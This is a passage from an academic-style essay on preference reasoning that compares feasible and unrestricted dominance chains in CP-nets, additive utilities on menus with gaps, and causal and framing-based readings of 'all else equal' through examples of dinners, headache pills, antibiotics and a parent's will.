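These preferences form a cycle, with each option preferred to the next: British Airways business, British Airways economy, Singapore economy, Singapore business, and back to British Airways business. Each option therefore dominates all the others. Suppose the traveller can't afford Singapore business, but can use air miles to upgrade on British Airways. Unrestricted chains can still pass through the unaffordable seat, so every remaining option is still worse than another. Allowing only feasible chains breaks the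 cycle, and British Airways business comes out best. The traveller has to choose among only these three flights, and the statements about them are consistent. That is a reply to one possible objection, that the traveller's preferences are incoherent and the budget merely hides it.

About a year later, the same four researchers had changed their view of their proposal. In *Constraint-based Preferential Optimization*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2005) treat the original definition as the usual one and call feasible chains an approximation to it. The approximation keeps every optimal outcome, because removing chains can only remove reasons for rejecting an outcome. It may also add outcomes that the original definition rejects, such as meat with red in the two-dish restaurant, and the researchers concede that the user may not want some of these.

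### Searching for the best feasible outcome

Allowing only feasible chains makes more outcomes count as optimal, but this was accepted because it also makes optimality much easier to check. If a feasible chain shows that one outcome is worse than another, the last flip in the chain starts from a better feasible outcome that differs from the worse one in only one attribute. So an outcome is optimal if no feasible change to a single attribute improves it. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the problem, even for nets with cycles.

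With unrestricted chains, the same check can be extremely hard. Goldsmith and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, even when exactly two outcomes are feasible. In the two-dish restaurant, the short menu doesn't help because the chain between the two dinners may pass through any number of dinners that nobody can order.

| Task | Unrestricted chains | Feasible chains |
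|---|---|---|
| Check that a given outcome is optimal | PSPACE-complete in general | linear time |
| Find one optimal outcome in a net without cycles | about as hard as finding any feasible outcome | NP-hard |
| Find further optimal outcomes | usually requires dominance tests | requires no dominance tests |

Finding a single optimal outcome is not very hard under either definition. Boutilier and colleagues extend the forward sweep into a search that tries each attribute's values from best to worst and backtracks whenever a choice cannot lead to a feasible outcome. If the kitchen can't serve white wine with fish, the search chooses fish, rules out white, and returns fish with red.

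The first feasible outcome that the search finds is always optimal, and no later outcome can dominate an earlier one. At the first attribute on which two outcomes differ, the attribute's parents have the same values in both, and the earlier outcome has the better value. A chain of improvements from the earlier outcome to the later one would have to make that attribute worse, which is possible only after a parent changes. The parent would then have to change back, which would require a change in one of its own parents, and so on up to an attribute that has no parents and so can never get worse. The search can therefore stop at any time and keep every outcome it has found so far.

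The search also skips the whole branch for a worse value of an attribute if that value allows no later choices that a better value rules out. Any outcome in that branch then has a feasible counterpart with the better value. In the kitchen without white wine for fish, both wines are available with meat, so after trying meat with red the program never needs to try meat with white. But it must compare meat with red against fish with red, because white wine is available only with meat. Finding all the optimal outcomes takes a lot of computation because of comparisons like this.

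Prestwich and colleagues avoid these comparisons by turning preferences into constraints. The row "with fish, white is better than red" becomes "if the main course is fish, and white could be served with everything else in the meal, the wine is white". A dinner that meets the original constraints and all the new ones is optimal under their definition, so an ordinary constraint solver can find it. Their 2005 method for the original definition starts with a similar translation that ignores feasibility. If the outcomes that are best in the whole net are all feasible, the method returns them and stops. Otherwise it may need dominance tests to find even one optimal outcome, whereas the search of Boutilier and colleagues never needs them for that.

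They also propose a series of approximations between the two definitions. Using feasible chains in effect means searching for a better outcome only one flip away. The approximations extend the search to two, three or more flips and allow the intermediate outcomes to be impossible. In the two-dish restaurant, two flips are enough to reject meat with red, because changing meat to fish and then red to white leads to a dinner on the menu. With enough flips, the result is the same as with unrestricted chains.

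When the statements contain cycles, there may be no optimal outcome. Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues (2006), in *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences*, point out that a cycle doesn't matter if some outcome outside it is undominated, because a program can recommend that outcome without asking the user more questions. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than detecting contradictions, which is PSPACE-complete. For problems in which no feasible outcome is undominated, the 2005 paper assigns penalties, and the program looks for the outcome with the lowest total. The largest penalty is for breaking a constraint, a smaller one is for missing a feasible improvement in one attribute, and the smallest is for not having the preferred value in some row.

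Later algorithms mostly replace dominance with something quicker to check. Wilson and Trabelsi (2011), in *Pruning Rules for Constrained Optimisation for Conditional Preferences*, discard an outcome if an earlier one is at least as good in every search tree that fits the user's statements. They also add two tests that save work partway through the search. If an outcome already found beats everything that could follow, the program can back up at once. If it beats nothing that could follow, the program can ignore that outcome until it leaves that part of the search. They found in experiments that these tests can make the search much faster. But their comparison ranks more pairs of outcomes than the user's statements do, so with the dessert net it could discard a meal the diner would have preferred.

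The method in *Solution Dominance over Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2018) has the opposite fault. Each time the solver finds an outcome, it adds a constraint on later outcomes. For CP-nets, a later outcome must have a better value than the earlier one for some attribute whose parents have the same values in both. This correctly rejects meat with red in the two-dish restaurant. But the method fails when the only feasible meals are fish with white and cheese, and meat with white and fruit. The fish meal dominates the meat meal, through a chain that changes the wine to red and back, but the method keeps both because fruit is the better dessert after white wine.

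One can also ask the user for more information until every pair of outcomes is ranked and only one feasible outcome can be best. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* proposes asking which of two attributes is more important whenever no arrow in the net connects them. In the dessert net, learning that the main course matters more than dessert is enough to complete the ranking of all eight meals. But such answers don't always complete the ranking, although the paper states a theorem that they do as long as the resulting graph has no cycle. Suppose the three attributes don't depend on one another, and one guest scores the better main course at 4 points, the better wine at 3 and the better dessert at 2, while another scores them at 6, 3 and 2. Both guests would say the main course matters more than the wine or the dessert, and the wine more than the dessert. Yet the first would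 give up the better main course to get both the better wine and the better dessert, and the second would not.

The same paper's other proposal is sound. The user supplies a lexicographic tree, which sorts outcomes by one attribute at a time, and an algorithm searches it from the best outcome down. The first feasible outcome it finds is better than every other feasible one, so it doesn't need to compare outcomes. Rauer and colleagues similarly use search trees to list the best few outcomes of an order that fits the user's statements, stopping once they have enough.

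### Adding up scores when the table has gaps

Impossible combinations affect numerical scores too, and they can make an additive model look better than it is. Recall the guest who ranks nine meals, with three grades of food and three of wine, in a way that no additive scores can match. Suppose that the restaurant stops serving simple food with excellent wine. The other eight meals now fit an additive model perfectly:

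| | Simple wine (0) | Good wine (4) | Excellent wine (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple food (0) | 0 | 4 | not served |
| Good food (6) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Excellent food (9) | 9 | 13 | 14 |

The totals rank the eight meals on the current menu in the guest's order, but they would mispredict the guest's choice if the missing meal came back. They give that meal 5 points, four fewer than excellent food with simple wine, although the guest prefers the missing meal. Any other additive scores that fit the eight meals would make the same mistake. The guest's choices among those meals imply that each single upgrade is worth more for food than for wine, so in an additive model the whole upgrade must be too.

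Gaps can also prevent additive scores from existing where we would expect them. Suppose that food and wine are each graded with any number from 0 to 3, and that the restaurant never serves a meal in which both grades are between 1 and 2. On a graph, the menu is a square with a square hole in the middle. A guest treats a point of food as worth a point of wine, except where both grades are above 2, where a point of wine is worth two points of food. These trade-offs are consistent with a single, transitive ranking of all the meals.

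Each side of the square has additive scores on its own. On the side where wine is above 2, we count each point of food above 2 as half a point. On the side where food is above 2, we count each point of wine above 2 as two points. The sides where food or wine is below 1 need no adjustment. But no single set of scores fits the whole menu. Where food is below 1, wine ranges from 0 to 3 and the guest always trades one point of wine for one point of food, which fixes the scores for wine. The side where wine is below 1 likewise fixes the scores for food. Together, these scores imply a one-for-one trade where both grades are above 2, but the guest doesn't trade at that rate there.

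Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) showed in *From Local to Global Additive Representation* that preferences can be additive in the neighbourhood of every outcome without being additive overall. They also gave conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the set of all outcomes must be connected, meaning in one piece, and so must each set of outcomes that share a value of one attribute and each set of equally good outcomes. The menu with a hole fails these conditions because the meals with food of grade 1.5 form two separate groups, one with poor wine and one with fine wine. A menu that excluded only the meals in one corner, such as those with the best food and the worst wine, would leave the meals at each grade connected.

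Gambles raise a similar difficulty, which Fishburn studied in *Utility Independence on Subsets of Product Sets* (1976). If a guest ranks gambles over wine in the same way with fish and with meat, the utilities of the wines with meat must be a shifted and stretched copy of their utilities with fish. To find the shift and the stretch, we need at least two wines, not equally good, that the restaurant serves with both dishes. If it serves only one wine with both, we can't tell from independence whether the choice of wine matters more with fish or with meat. Keeney's formulas have a further problem. Their scaling constants come from outcomes with one attribute at its best and all the others at their worst, and such extreme combinations are often the impossible ones.

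### When is an impossible outcome good evidence?

An analyst can still ask about impossible combinations, and a CP-net's tables cover them too. I think whether the answers should affect the ranking of real outcomes depends on why the combinations are impossible.

Often a combination is possible in general but unavailable in a particular case. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone writing a multimedia message who prefers to show a video in colour, and prefers a small image if it is in colour and a large one if it is in black and white. The writer doesn't know which devices people will use to read the message, and some have no colour screen, so a program has to pick the best display that each device can manage. The writer's preferences are the same whatever the device, so it would be odd to ignore some of them because a particular reader's screen can't show colour. Similarly, buyers configuring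 a product on a website know what they like but may not know which parts fit together, while the manufacturer knows which parts fit but may not know what buyers like. Boutilier and colleagues therefore keep preferences and constraints separate.

Other combinations make no sense. If we describe dinners by whether they include wine and by the colour of the wine, we get combinations such as "no wine, and the wine is white". Nobody can say whether that is better than "no wine, and the wine is red". A chain that passes through such a combination depends on an answer the user could not have given. It is safer to use only chains in which every combination is feasible, or to choose better attributes, such as a single wine attribute with the values white, red and no wine.

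Other combinations fall between these cases because we can imagine them but have never had to consider them. The short, trim person in Doyle and Wellman's example is one. With such combinations, a general statement may cover more than the speaker had in mind. Someone who says "fish over meat" in a restaurant that always serves white with fish may never have thought about fish with red. The net still treats the statement as covering fish with red, and uses it to rank the two dinners on the menu.

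Asking about every such case would be a poor use of the user's time. *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making* warns that effort spent on detailed preferences over infeasible outcomes can be wasted. Boutilier and colleagues suggest finding the feasible outcomes first and asking only about values that might matter for them. If the menu is short, asking about the real options directly is easier still. If the diner in the two-dish restaurant says that meat with red is better than fish with white, at least one statement in the net is false. Both statements the chain relies on concern fish with red, which this diner cannot order.

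## What should be held fixed when one attribute causes another?

Even when every combination of attribute values can occur, changing one attribute may change another. Suppose someone with a headache is deciding whether to take a pill. Relief is worth 10 to this person, and taking the pill costs 1. The headache clears up with probability 0.8 if they take the pill and 0.2 if they don't. All four outcomes are possible, with these utilities:

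| | Relief | No relief |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 9 | −1 |
| No pill | 10 | 0 |

If we compare outcomes with the same relief, not taking the pill is better by 1. If we let relief respond to the pill, taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, against 0.2 × 10 = 2 for not taking it, so taking it is better by 5. People could describe either comparison as "all else equal", depending on whether "all else" includes the headache or only what the pill doesn't affect.

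This person has simple preferences. They prefer relief to no relief and no pill to a pill. Their utilities are additive, and a CP-net with no arrows represents these preferences. The only difficulty is that pills cause relief.

### Holding the effects fixed

Theories that describe outcomes by attributes usually hold effects fixed, because they treat an effect like any other attribute. Von Wright's rule, for example, keeps every unmentioned atomic sentence constant, including "the headache clears up". By Wellman and Doyle's definition, not taking the pill is a goal, because skipping it is better whether or not the headache clears up. Yet skipping the pill lowers the person's expected utility from 7 to 2. Wellman and Doyle warn that achieving a goal can have such bad consequences through the goal's probabilistic or logical relation to other attributes.

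The CP-net ranks outcomes accurately, and its best outcome, relief without a pill, is what the person would most like. But nobody can choose relief directly, so a program that treated "no pill over pill" as advice would leave its user with a headache four times out of five.

Comparisons with the effects held fixed are still useful, because they show what a person wants for its own sake. Von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest on liking alone, from extrinsic ones, which rest on some further reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of two people who prefer claret to hock, another wine. One likes the taste better, and the other thinks claret is better for her health. Holding health fixed removes only the second person's reason. Similarly, holding relief fixed shows that the person with the headache doesn't like pills for their own sake.

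But if we hold every effect fixed, we lose intrinsic preferences too. Taste is also an effect of drinking claret, and someone who likes claret only for its taste would be just as happy with a hock that tasted the same. So we have to decide which effects belong to the thing itself. We make this decision when we choose a list of attributes, often without noticing. If the list includes health but not taste, we hold health fixed and let taste change with the wine. The pill's cost of 1 may likewise be its price or its bitter aftertaste, both effects of taking it that the list leaves out.

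### Holding only the background fixed

To decide whether to take a pill, we need to know what would follow from taking it. In *A logic for instrumental obligation*, Yan and He (2025) calculate such consequences with a causal model. The background of such a model consists of variables whose values are set from outside. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the rest. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value, leave the background as it was, and recalculate everything else. This is called an intervention.

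In Yan and He's example, John wants to lose weight and can exercise or take weight-loss pills. Either would work, but the pills also cause side effects, and avoiding those matters more than losing weight. At present he does neither. An intervention that makes him exercise leads to weight loss without side effects, while one that makes him take the pills leads to both. Yan and He conclude that John ought to exercise in order to lose weight.

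Comparing only cases that are alike in every other respect would miss this. The equations allow only four cases: exercise alone, pills alone, both, and neither. The only two that differ in a single respect are pills alone and pills with exercise. John loses weight and suffers side effects in each, so comparing them gives him no reason to exercise.

*A Logic for Desire Based on Causal Inference* (2021) defines desire along the same lines. A person desires something if they prefer the outcome that making it true would bring about. Someone can therefore desire to take a pill even though, with the state of their headache held fixed, they would prefer not to have taken one.

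John's options have certain effects, but the headache pill does not. To hold the background fixed, we need to sort headaches by how they would respond. If the pill never prevents a headache from clearing up, the probabilities imply three kinds:

| What the headache would do | Share of headaches | Utility with pill | Utility without | Gain from pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear up either way | 20% | 9 | 10 | −1 |
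| Clear up only with the pill | 60% | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Persist either way | 20% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The pill is better in one row and worse in the other two. Doyle and colleagues' rule for "all else equal" requires the same verdict in every comparison, so under it the person prefers neither option. To get a verdict, we have to average the gains, weighted by probability, which gives 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5. A causal model determines which outcomes to compare, but when the comparisons disagree we also need probabilities, and one attraction of all-else-equal statements was that people could make them without knowing probabilities.

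We also need to know whose causal model to use. Two results suggest that we could infer a person's model from their choices. *Subjective Causality* (2024) considers preferences between actions, including conditional actions such as "if it is raining, do this, otherwise do that". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the person as maximizing expected utility in some causal model, with probabilities for the background and utilities for the outcomes. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives axioms under which a person's preferences determine a unique causal graph. These models describe what the person believes, which may be false. Two people who rank all four outcomes identically can still disagree about whether taking the pill is better, all else equal, because only one of them believes it works.

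Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, uses a simpler distinction, between what an agent can influence and what it can't. His example is a robot that prepares an office. When it rains, the user likes tea and a high thermostat setting, and otherwise coffee and a low one. The robot expects rain because the sky is overcast, and it knows that the thermostat is low. If it held everything it knows fixed, it would leave the thermostat alone. Boutilier's rule holds only the weather fixed, so the robot makes tea and turns up the heat. To keep the model simple, he assumes that changing one thing the robot controls changes nothing else. This is adequate for the thermostat, but it means the rule can't represent a pill's effect on a headache. Boutilier says that a fuller version should include causal structure.

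### Comparing normal cases or nearby ones

Boutilier also noticed that people often have normal circumstances in mind when they state a preference. Someone might prefer to drive to work when it rains, and not want an umbrella when driving. Their best rainy day is then one without an umbrella. But if they usually can't drive, it still sounds sensible for them to say "I want my umbrella if it's raining", because they mean a normal rainy day.

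To represent such statements, Boutilier ranks outcomes twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are. An agent works out what to expect from the facts it has, then chooses what is best given those expectations. If it learns that the sky is cloudy, it expects rain and brings the umbrella. If it then learns that it won't rain, it leaves the umbrella at home. Van Benthem and colleagues can also express preferences under normal conditions, but whoever builds the model has to list those conditions. In Boutilier's logic, they follow from the normality ranking and can change as new facts arrive.

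We can apply this idea to the headache by comparing the most normal outcome of each choice. The headache normally clears up with the pill and persists without it, so the comparison is 9 against 0, which overstates the pill's benefit. This method can also favour the wrong option. If the pill raised the chance of relief only from 0.2 to 0.4, the headache would normally persist either way, so not taking the pill would look better by 1, even though taking it would be better by 1 on average. Boutilier acknowledges that settling expectations before consulting preferences differs from expected utility, which weighs the two against each other. His approach is safest when exceptions are rare and not much worse than the normal case.

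We could instead compare the cases closest to the actual one. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, describe a man considering buying a fire alarm. He imagines his home with the alarm and the same furniture, cat and fireplace, and compares this with his home as it is. In their logic, a selection function picks one possible world to represent each proposition, usually one that resembles the actual world. A person prefers p to q if the world picked for p has higher utility than the world picked for q.

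Because this rule compares only two worlds, it can always rank two propositions when both are possible, and the resulting preferences are always transitive. But the ranking can depend on the starting world. A diner who has red wine would prefer to switch to white if the meal is fish, but keep the red if it is meat.

Whether taking the pill looks better or worse depends on which worlds count as close. Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, define closeness by atomic sentences. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it differs from the actual world on only some of the sentences on which the other does. Suppose the person has not taken the pill and still has a headache. The closest world with the pill differs only in the pill, so the headache persists there too, and the pill looks worse by 1. This definition relies on a full product of attributes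 and amounts to holding the pill's effects fixed. For relief to follow, the closest world has to be one where this particular headache responds to the pill as it really would, and we again need a causal model to identify that world.

Their earlier theory is more flexible because its utilities are expected utilities. The value of a home with a fire alarm, for example, already includes the owner's confidence that the alarm will work. If the imagined world leaves open whether the headache clears up, the pill can likewise be worth 7. Osherson and Weinstein also recognize that there may be no closest world. If we imagine winter ending slightly earlier, for instance, we can always imagine a smaller change. They reply that people only need to think of a salient example, such as a winter one week shorter. This is psychologically plausible, but two people may think of different examples and so hold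 different things fixed.

### Averaging over everything else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took another approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which does not hold anything fixed. The desirability of a proposition p is the average utility of the outcomes where p is true, weighted by how probable each outcome is given p:

V(p) = Σ P(ω | p) × u(ω), summed over the outcomes ω where p is true.

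Boutilier points out that this differs from his own comparisons, which look only at the best outcomes on each side. For the pill, comparing the best outcomes gives 9 against 10, while Jeffrey's formula gives 7 against 2.

The formula doesn't require a product of attributes. If the four dinners have utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 and are equally likely, a wine that suits the food has a desirability of 0.7 and one that doesn't has 0.35. These numbers are the same whether we describe the dinners by their wine or by whether the wine suits the food. Impossible combinations have a probability of zero, so they don't affect the desirabilities.

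The verdict now depends heavily on the probabilities, however. With equally likely dinners, red wine is slightly better than white, at 0.55 against 0.5. In a restaurant where nine out of ten white wines come with fish and nine out of ten reds come with meat, white is better, at 0.9 against 0.43. Most of that difference comes from the diner's preference for fish. Saying that the diner prefers white wine "all else equal" would be misleading, because the food usually differs too.

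A familiar objection to Jeffrey's theory is that correlation is not causation. Suppose half of all headaches are mild and half are bad, and people take the pill for 10% of the mild ones and 90% of the bad ones:

| Headache | Chance of relief with pill | Chance of relief without | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | +3 |

The pill is worth taking for either kind of headache. But nine out of ten people who take it have a bad headache, so only 54% of them get relief, compared with 64% of those who don't take it. Jeffrey's formula gives a higher value to not taking the pill (6.4) than to taking it (4.4), because taking it is a sign of a bad headache. If we hold severity fixed, taking the pill is better by 2 on average.

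A defender of Jeffrey can reply that people know how bad their own headaches are. Once they take this into account, the misleading correlation disappears and the formula assigns a higher value to taking the pill. This reply works for headaches, but it requires the person to know what links their choice to the outcome. Causal decision theorists avoid relying on such knowledge by evaluating acts only by their effects.

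Boutilier's robot can distinguish evidence from causes in this way. On an overcast day, a high thermostat setting may be a sign of rain, because the user expected rain and turned the heat up the night before. The robot can use the setting to predict the weather and then change the setting, without assuming that turning the heat down would prevent rain.

### Using causes to shorten the list

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Olav Benjamin Vassend of the University of Inland Norway uses causal knowledge to work out which other attributes can make a difference to something's value. He defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once y is already the case:

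u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

He proves that, under mild assumptions, subtraction is the only formula with results that don't depend on the zero of the utility scale and that change in proportion to its unit.

Both readings of the pill example fit this notation. Given relief, taking the pill is worth 1 less than not taking it, because u(pill, relief) is 9 and u(no pill, relief) is 10. If we leave relief unspecified and measure value by expected utility, u(pill) is 7 and u(no pill) is 2.

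Vassend's condition applies to a graph with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. It requires that

u(x | e, n) = u(x | e),

where e gives the values of all of X's direct effects, and n gives the values of any other variables that are not causes of X, even indirectly. In other words, once we know a variable's direct effects, nothing else except its causes can change what it adds. The direct effects are said to screen the variable off from the rest. This reverses a standard principle about probability, on which a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything that isn't one of its effects.

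Vassend illustrates the condition with the patient taking an antibiotic, which directly affects symptom relief and adverse reactions. Some patients have a risk factor that makes an adverse reaction more likely, so the drug is a worse choice for them when we don't yet know how they will respond. Once we specify whether a patient gets relief and whether they have a reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug. If researchers discovered that the risk factor doesn't cause adverse reactions, the condition would make it irrelevant even before we know how the patient will respond.

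This can greatly reduce the number of variables in "all else". The antibiotic graph has eight variables, so von Wright's rule would hold the other seven fixed when we evaluate the drug. If a doctor intervenes to give the drug, Vassend's condition requires holding only two fixed, relief and adverse reactions.

Vassend proves that the condition follows from three assumptions. First, a variable influences later events only through its direct effects, so once these are fixed, later events can't change what the variable adds. Second, an intervention's value depends on its effects, and on other matters only if they influence those effects. Third, an intervention doesn't change the utilities in parts of the graph that it leaves alone. Many doctors and policymakers would accept these assumptions for most of their decisions, although the second is controversial in ethics.

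The graph must also be "value sufficient", which means that it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, if drinking orange juice and taking a medication together cause a nasty side effect, a graph that includes both must also include the side effect. Someone who doesn't know about the side effect might think that the value of drinking the juice has nothing to do with the medication.

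The four dinners show why this requirement matters. In a graph with only main course and wine, neither causes the other and they have no shared effect, so the condition implies that the value of the wine doesn't depend on the main course. For the diner, it clearly does. The natural explanation is that the graph leaves out a shared effect, how much the diner enjoys the meal. Once we specify that enjoyment, the main course plausibly no longer affects the value of the wine.

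### When causal beliefs change

If a utility function satisfies the condition, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, which is its value given its direct effects. When the causal graph changes, we need to revise only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed. If we discover a shared effect, we add a term for it and revise the terms for its direct causes. An intervention on a variable cuts the arrows leading into it, so we revise only the terms for its former direct causes.

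Vassend gives an example with made-up numbers. High patient welfare is worth 100, symptom relief 10, a long hospital stay −10 and an adverse reaction −30. Giving the antibiotic adds 5 if the patient gets relief and has no reaction. A patient who takes the antibiotic and has high welfare, symptom relief, a short stay and no reaction therefore has a total of 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. If the doctors prevent adverse reactions with another medicine, the antibiotic can no longer cause them, so its term depends only on relief. Vassend sets that term at 2 when the patient gets relief. The other terms don't change, so the total becomes 112.

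The total should probably stay the same, because in both cases the patient takes the antibiotic, gets relief, has no reaction and goes home healthy. In standard decision theory, new causal information changes the probabilities of outcomes but not the utility of a complete outcome. If the second medicine has a drawback, the total could include a separate term for it.

Vassend's procedure is more convincing for incomplete descriptions, where the value of an act includes what we expect it to lead to, as in his opening example. A headache pill is more valuable to someone who has a headache, but it would not be if we learned that the pill has no effect. In our example, learning this would change the pill's advantage of 5 to a disadvantage of 1, although the utilities of all four outcomes would stay the same.

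Vassend applies the condition to values given direct effects, and does not use it to restrict expected utilities. A factor that makes symptom relief more likely can have no effect on the antibiotic's value once we specify whether symptoms are relieved, but still matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it. The condition also allows a variable's causes to affect its value, so people who judge acts by their motives can accept it. It covers only variables that can stand in causal relations, which excludes abstract claims such as "utilitarianism is true". It assumes a single known graph without cycles, and the graph's value sufficiency is always a working assumption. Vassend claims that rational decisions should "often" satisfy the condition, and leaves its full scope open.

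### A parent who wants equal shares

Some reasonable preferences do seem to violate the condition. Imagine a parent writing a will, who can leave a legacy to Ann, to Ben, to both or to neither. Ann and Ben live far apart, and neither will ever learn what the other received. The parent wants them to have the money but cares even more about treating them equally:

| | Ben gets a legacy | Ben gets nothing |
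|---|---|---|
| Ann gets a legacy | 10 | 4 |
| Ann gets nothing | 4 | 6 |

A legacy for Ann adds 6 if Ben also gets one, and subtracts 2 if he doesn't. Neither legacy causes the other, and we can suppose they have no effects in common. Vassend's condition then requires Ann's legacy to add the same amount in both cases, but it doesn't.

In the dinner example, we could add the diner's enjoyment as a missing shared effect. We can't add the parent's satisfaction here, because the parent will be dead when the legacies are paid out. Adding "Ann and Ben are treated equally" doesn't work either, because this is true by definition whenever both or neither have a legacy, and is not a later event that the legacies cause. If facts like this counted as effects, we could answer any counterexample to the condition by adding such a fact, and the condition would no longer rule out any preferences.

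It is more natural to say that the parent rejects one of Vassend's assumptions. For the parent, the value of giving Ann a legacy depends partly on what happens to Ben, even though the gift doesn't affect him and he doesn't influence what it does for her. This isn't irrational. The assumption is a reasonable default for choosing medicines, where people mostly care about results, but a poor one for someone who cares about how benefits are distributed. In a case like the will, we can't determine from a causal graph whether Ben's legacy belongs in "all else" when we evaluate Ann's, so we have to ask the parent.

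## Does a preference survive a change of attributes?

Equal treatment can be an attribute even if it is not an effect of the parent's legacies. "Ann and Ben are treated equally" is true or false of each outcome, just as "Ann gets a legacy" is, and together the two statements identify the outcome. With these attributes, equal treatment is better whether or not Ann gets a legacy (10 against 4, and 6 against 4). A legacy for Ann is better if treatment is equal (10 against 6) and makes no difference if it is unequal (4 against 4). The parent's preferences are the same as before, but Ann's legacy, which was sometimes a bad thing, now never is, because changing it while equality stays fixed also changes Ben's.

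### Framings and goals

Wellman and Doyle give exact terms for discussing such shifts. A framing assigns each outcome a list of attribute values, with no two outcomes sharing a list. It gives the outcomes new names without adding or merging any. A framing is exact if every combination of attribute values is a real outcome. Suppose that one of the attributes is whether p is true. Then p is a goal in that framing if

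(p, z) ≽ (not p, z) for every residual z that occurs both with p and without it.

It is a strict goal if at least one of these comparisons is strict.

Consider a person who prefers to stay out of the rain, wants to wear a raincoat only when in the rain, and prefers their dog to be free of fleas. All eight combinations of raincoat, rain and fleas are possible. With these three attributes, "no fleas" and "not in the rain" are goals, but neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal.

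Now replace "out in the rain" with two new attributes, "wearing a raincoat away from the rain" and "without a raincoat away from the rain". Leaving out the dog, the descriptions are as follows:

| Situation | Raincoat | Raincoat, away from rain | No raincoat, away from rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
| No raincoat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Raincoat, away from the rain | yes | yes | no |
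| No raincoat, away from the rain | no | no | yes |

The two situations in the rain are the only pair that differ just in whether the person wears a raincoat, and wearing one is better there. Wearing a raincoat is therefore a strict goal in this framing, though the person still dislikes wearing one indoors.

By Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2, something similar can happen to any property that is good in some cases and bad in others. If neither p nor "not p" is a strict goal in some framing, then either p makes no difference to preference in any framing, or one framing makes p a strict goal and another makes "not p" a strict goal. Such framings are usually easy to construct. We choose an outcome with p that is better than one without it, give the two the same residual, and give every other outcome a residual of its own. The new framing compares only the chosen pair, so p is a strict goal.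 Choosing a pair in which the outcome with p is worse makes "not p" a strict goal. For the diner, who wants white wine with fish and red with meat, comparing only the fish dinners makes white wine a strict goal, and comparing only the meat dinners makes red wine a strict goal.

The proposition also requires the original framing to be exact. If every dinner has its own residual, no two dinners can be compared, so fish is not a strict goal. But no framing can make meat a strict goal for this diner, because both meat dinners rank below both fish dinners.

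### Three descriptions of four dinners

The raincoat framing looks like a trick because it removes the comparisons that would have counted against raincoats. An exact framing with two-valued attributes can't do that, since every outcome takes part in a comparison for each attribute. But the choice of framing still matters. Let a dinner be matched if the wine suits the food. We can describe the four dinners exactly by any two of main course, wine and match:

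| Attributes | The diner's preferences, all else equal | Pairs not compared | Strict rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main course, wine | fish over meat; white with fish, red with meat | none | 1 |
| Main course, match | fish over meat; matched over unmatched | fish with red and meat with red | 2 |
| Match, wine | with white, matched; with red, unmatched; if matched, white; if unmatched, red | fish with white and fish with red; meat with red and meat with white | 4 |

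When the attributes are main course and match, neither preference has a condition. Even additive scores now work, though they failed for main course and wine. If fish scores 2 and a match scores 1, the four dinners score 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the diner's favorite to least favorite.

However, under this simpler description we can't rank fish with red against meat with red without asking the diner which attribute matters more. If the attributes are main course and wine, the diner has to give a more complicated answer about wine but never has to say which attribute matters more.

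When the attributes are match and wine, the preference over each depends on the other, and the CP-net has a cycle. Its four comparisons only rank each fish dinner above each meat dinner, so all we learn is that the diner prefers fish, even though the main course isn't one of the attributes.

The choice of attributes also affects the dispute about the restaurant that sells only fish with white wine and meat with red. If we replace the wine attribute with one for whether the wine matches the dish, "fish over meat" ranks the two dinners directly, without relying on a dinner that isn't on the menu, and fish with white is optimal under both definitions.

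The philosopher David Miller used the same kind of redescription to argue against measuring how close a theory is to the truth by counting its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument in its entry on truthlikeness. Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or neither. The number of errors in a forecast depends on which conditions we count:

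| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

We defined "Minnesotan" using "hot" and "rainy", but we could equally well start with "hot" and "Minnesotan" and define rainy weather as weather that is both or neither. So the way we defined "Minnesotan" doesn't make it an artificial condition. The same is true of the dinners. We can define a matched dinner as one that has both fish and white wine or neither, or we can start with "has fish" and "matched" and define a dinner with white wine as one that is both or neither, so logic alone gives us no reason to treat wine as basic and match as derived.

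The encyclopedia describes two replies. The first is that some properties are more natural than others, and that developed science is our best guide to which ones are. This might favour the colour of the wine over its suitability, but the diner may still care about suitability. The second is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, because what makes something a particular possibility depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it. This is hard to accept for dinners, because describing fish and white wine differently doesn't give the diner a different meal.

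### When a goal carries over

Wellman and Doyle also studied which goals survive a change of framing. Suppose that framings F and G both include the attribute p. F subsumes G if the residual in G always determines the residual in F. Any two outcomes with the same residual in G then have the same residual in F, so F includes all of G's comparisons. Two results follow, which make up their Proposition 1:

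- If p is a goal in F, it is a goal in G.
- If p is a strict goal in G, "not p" is not a goal in F.

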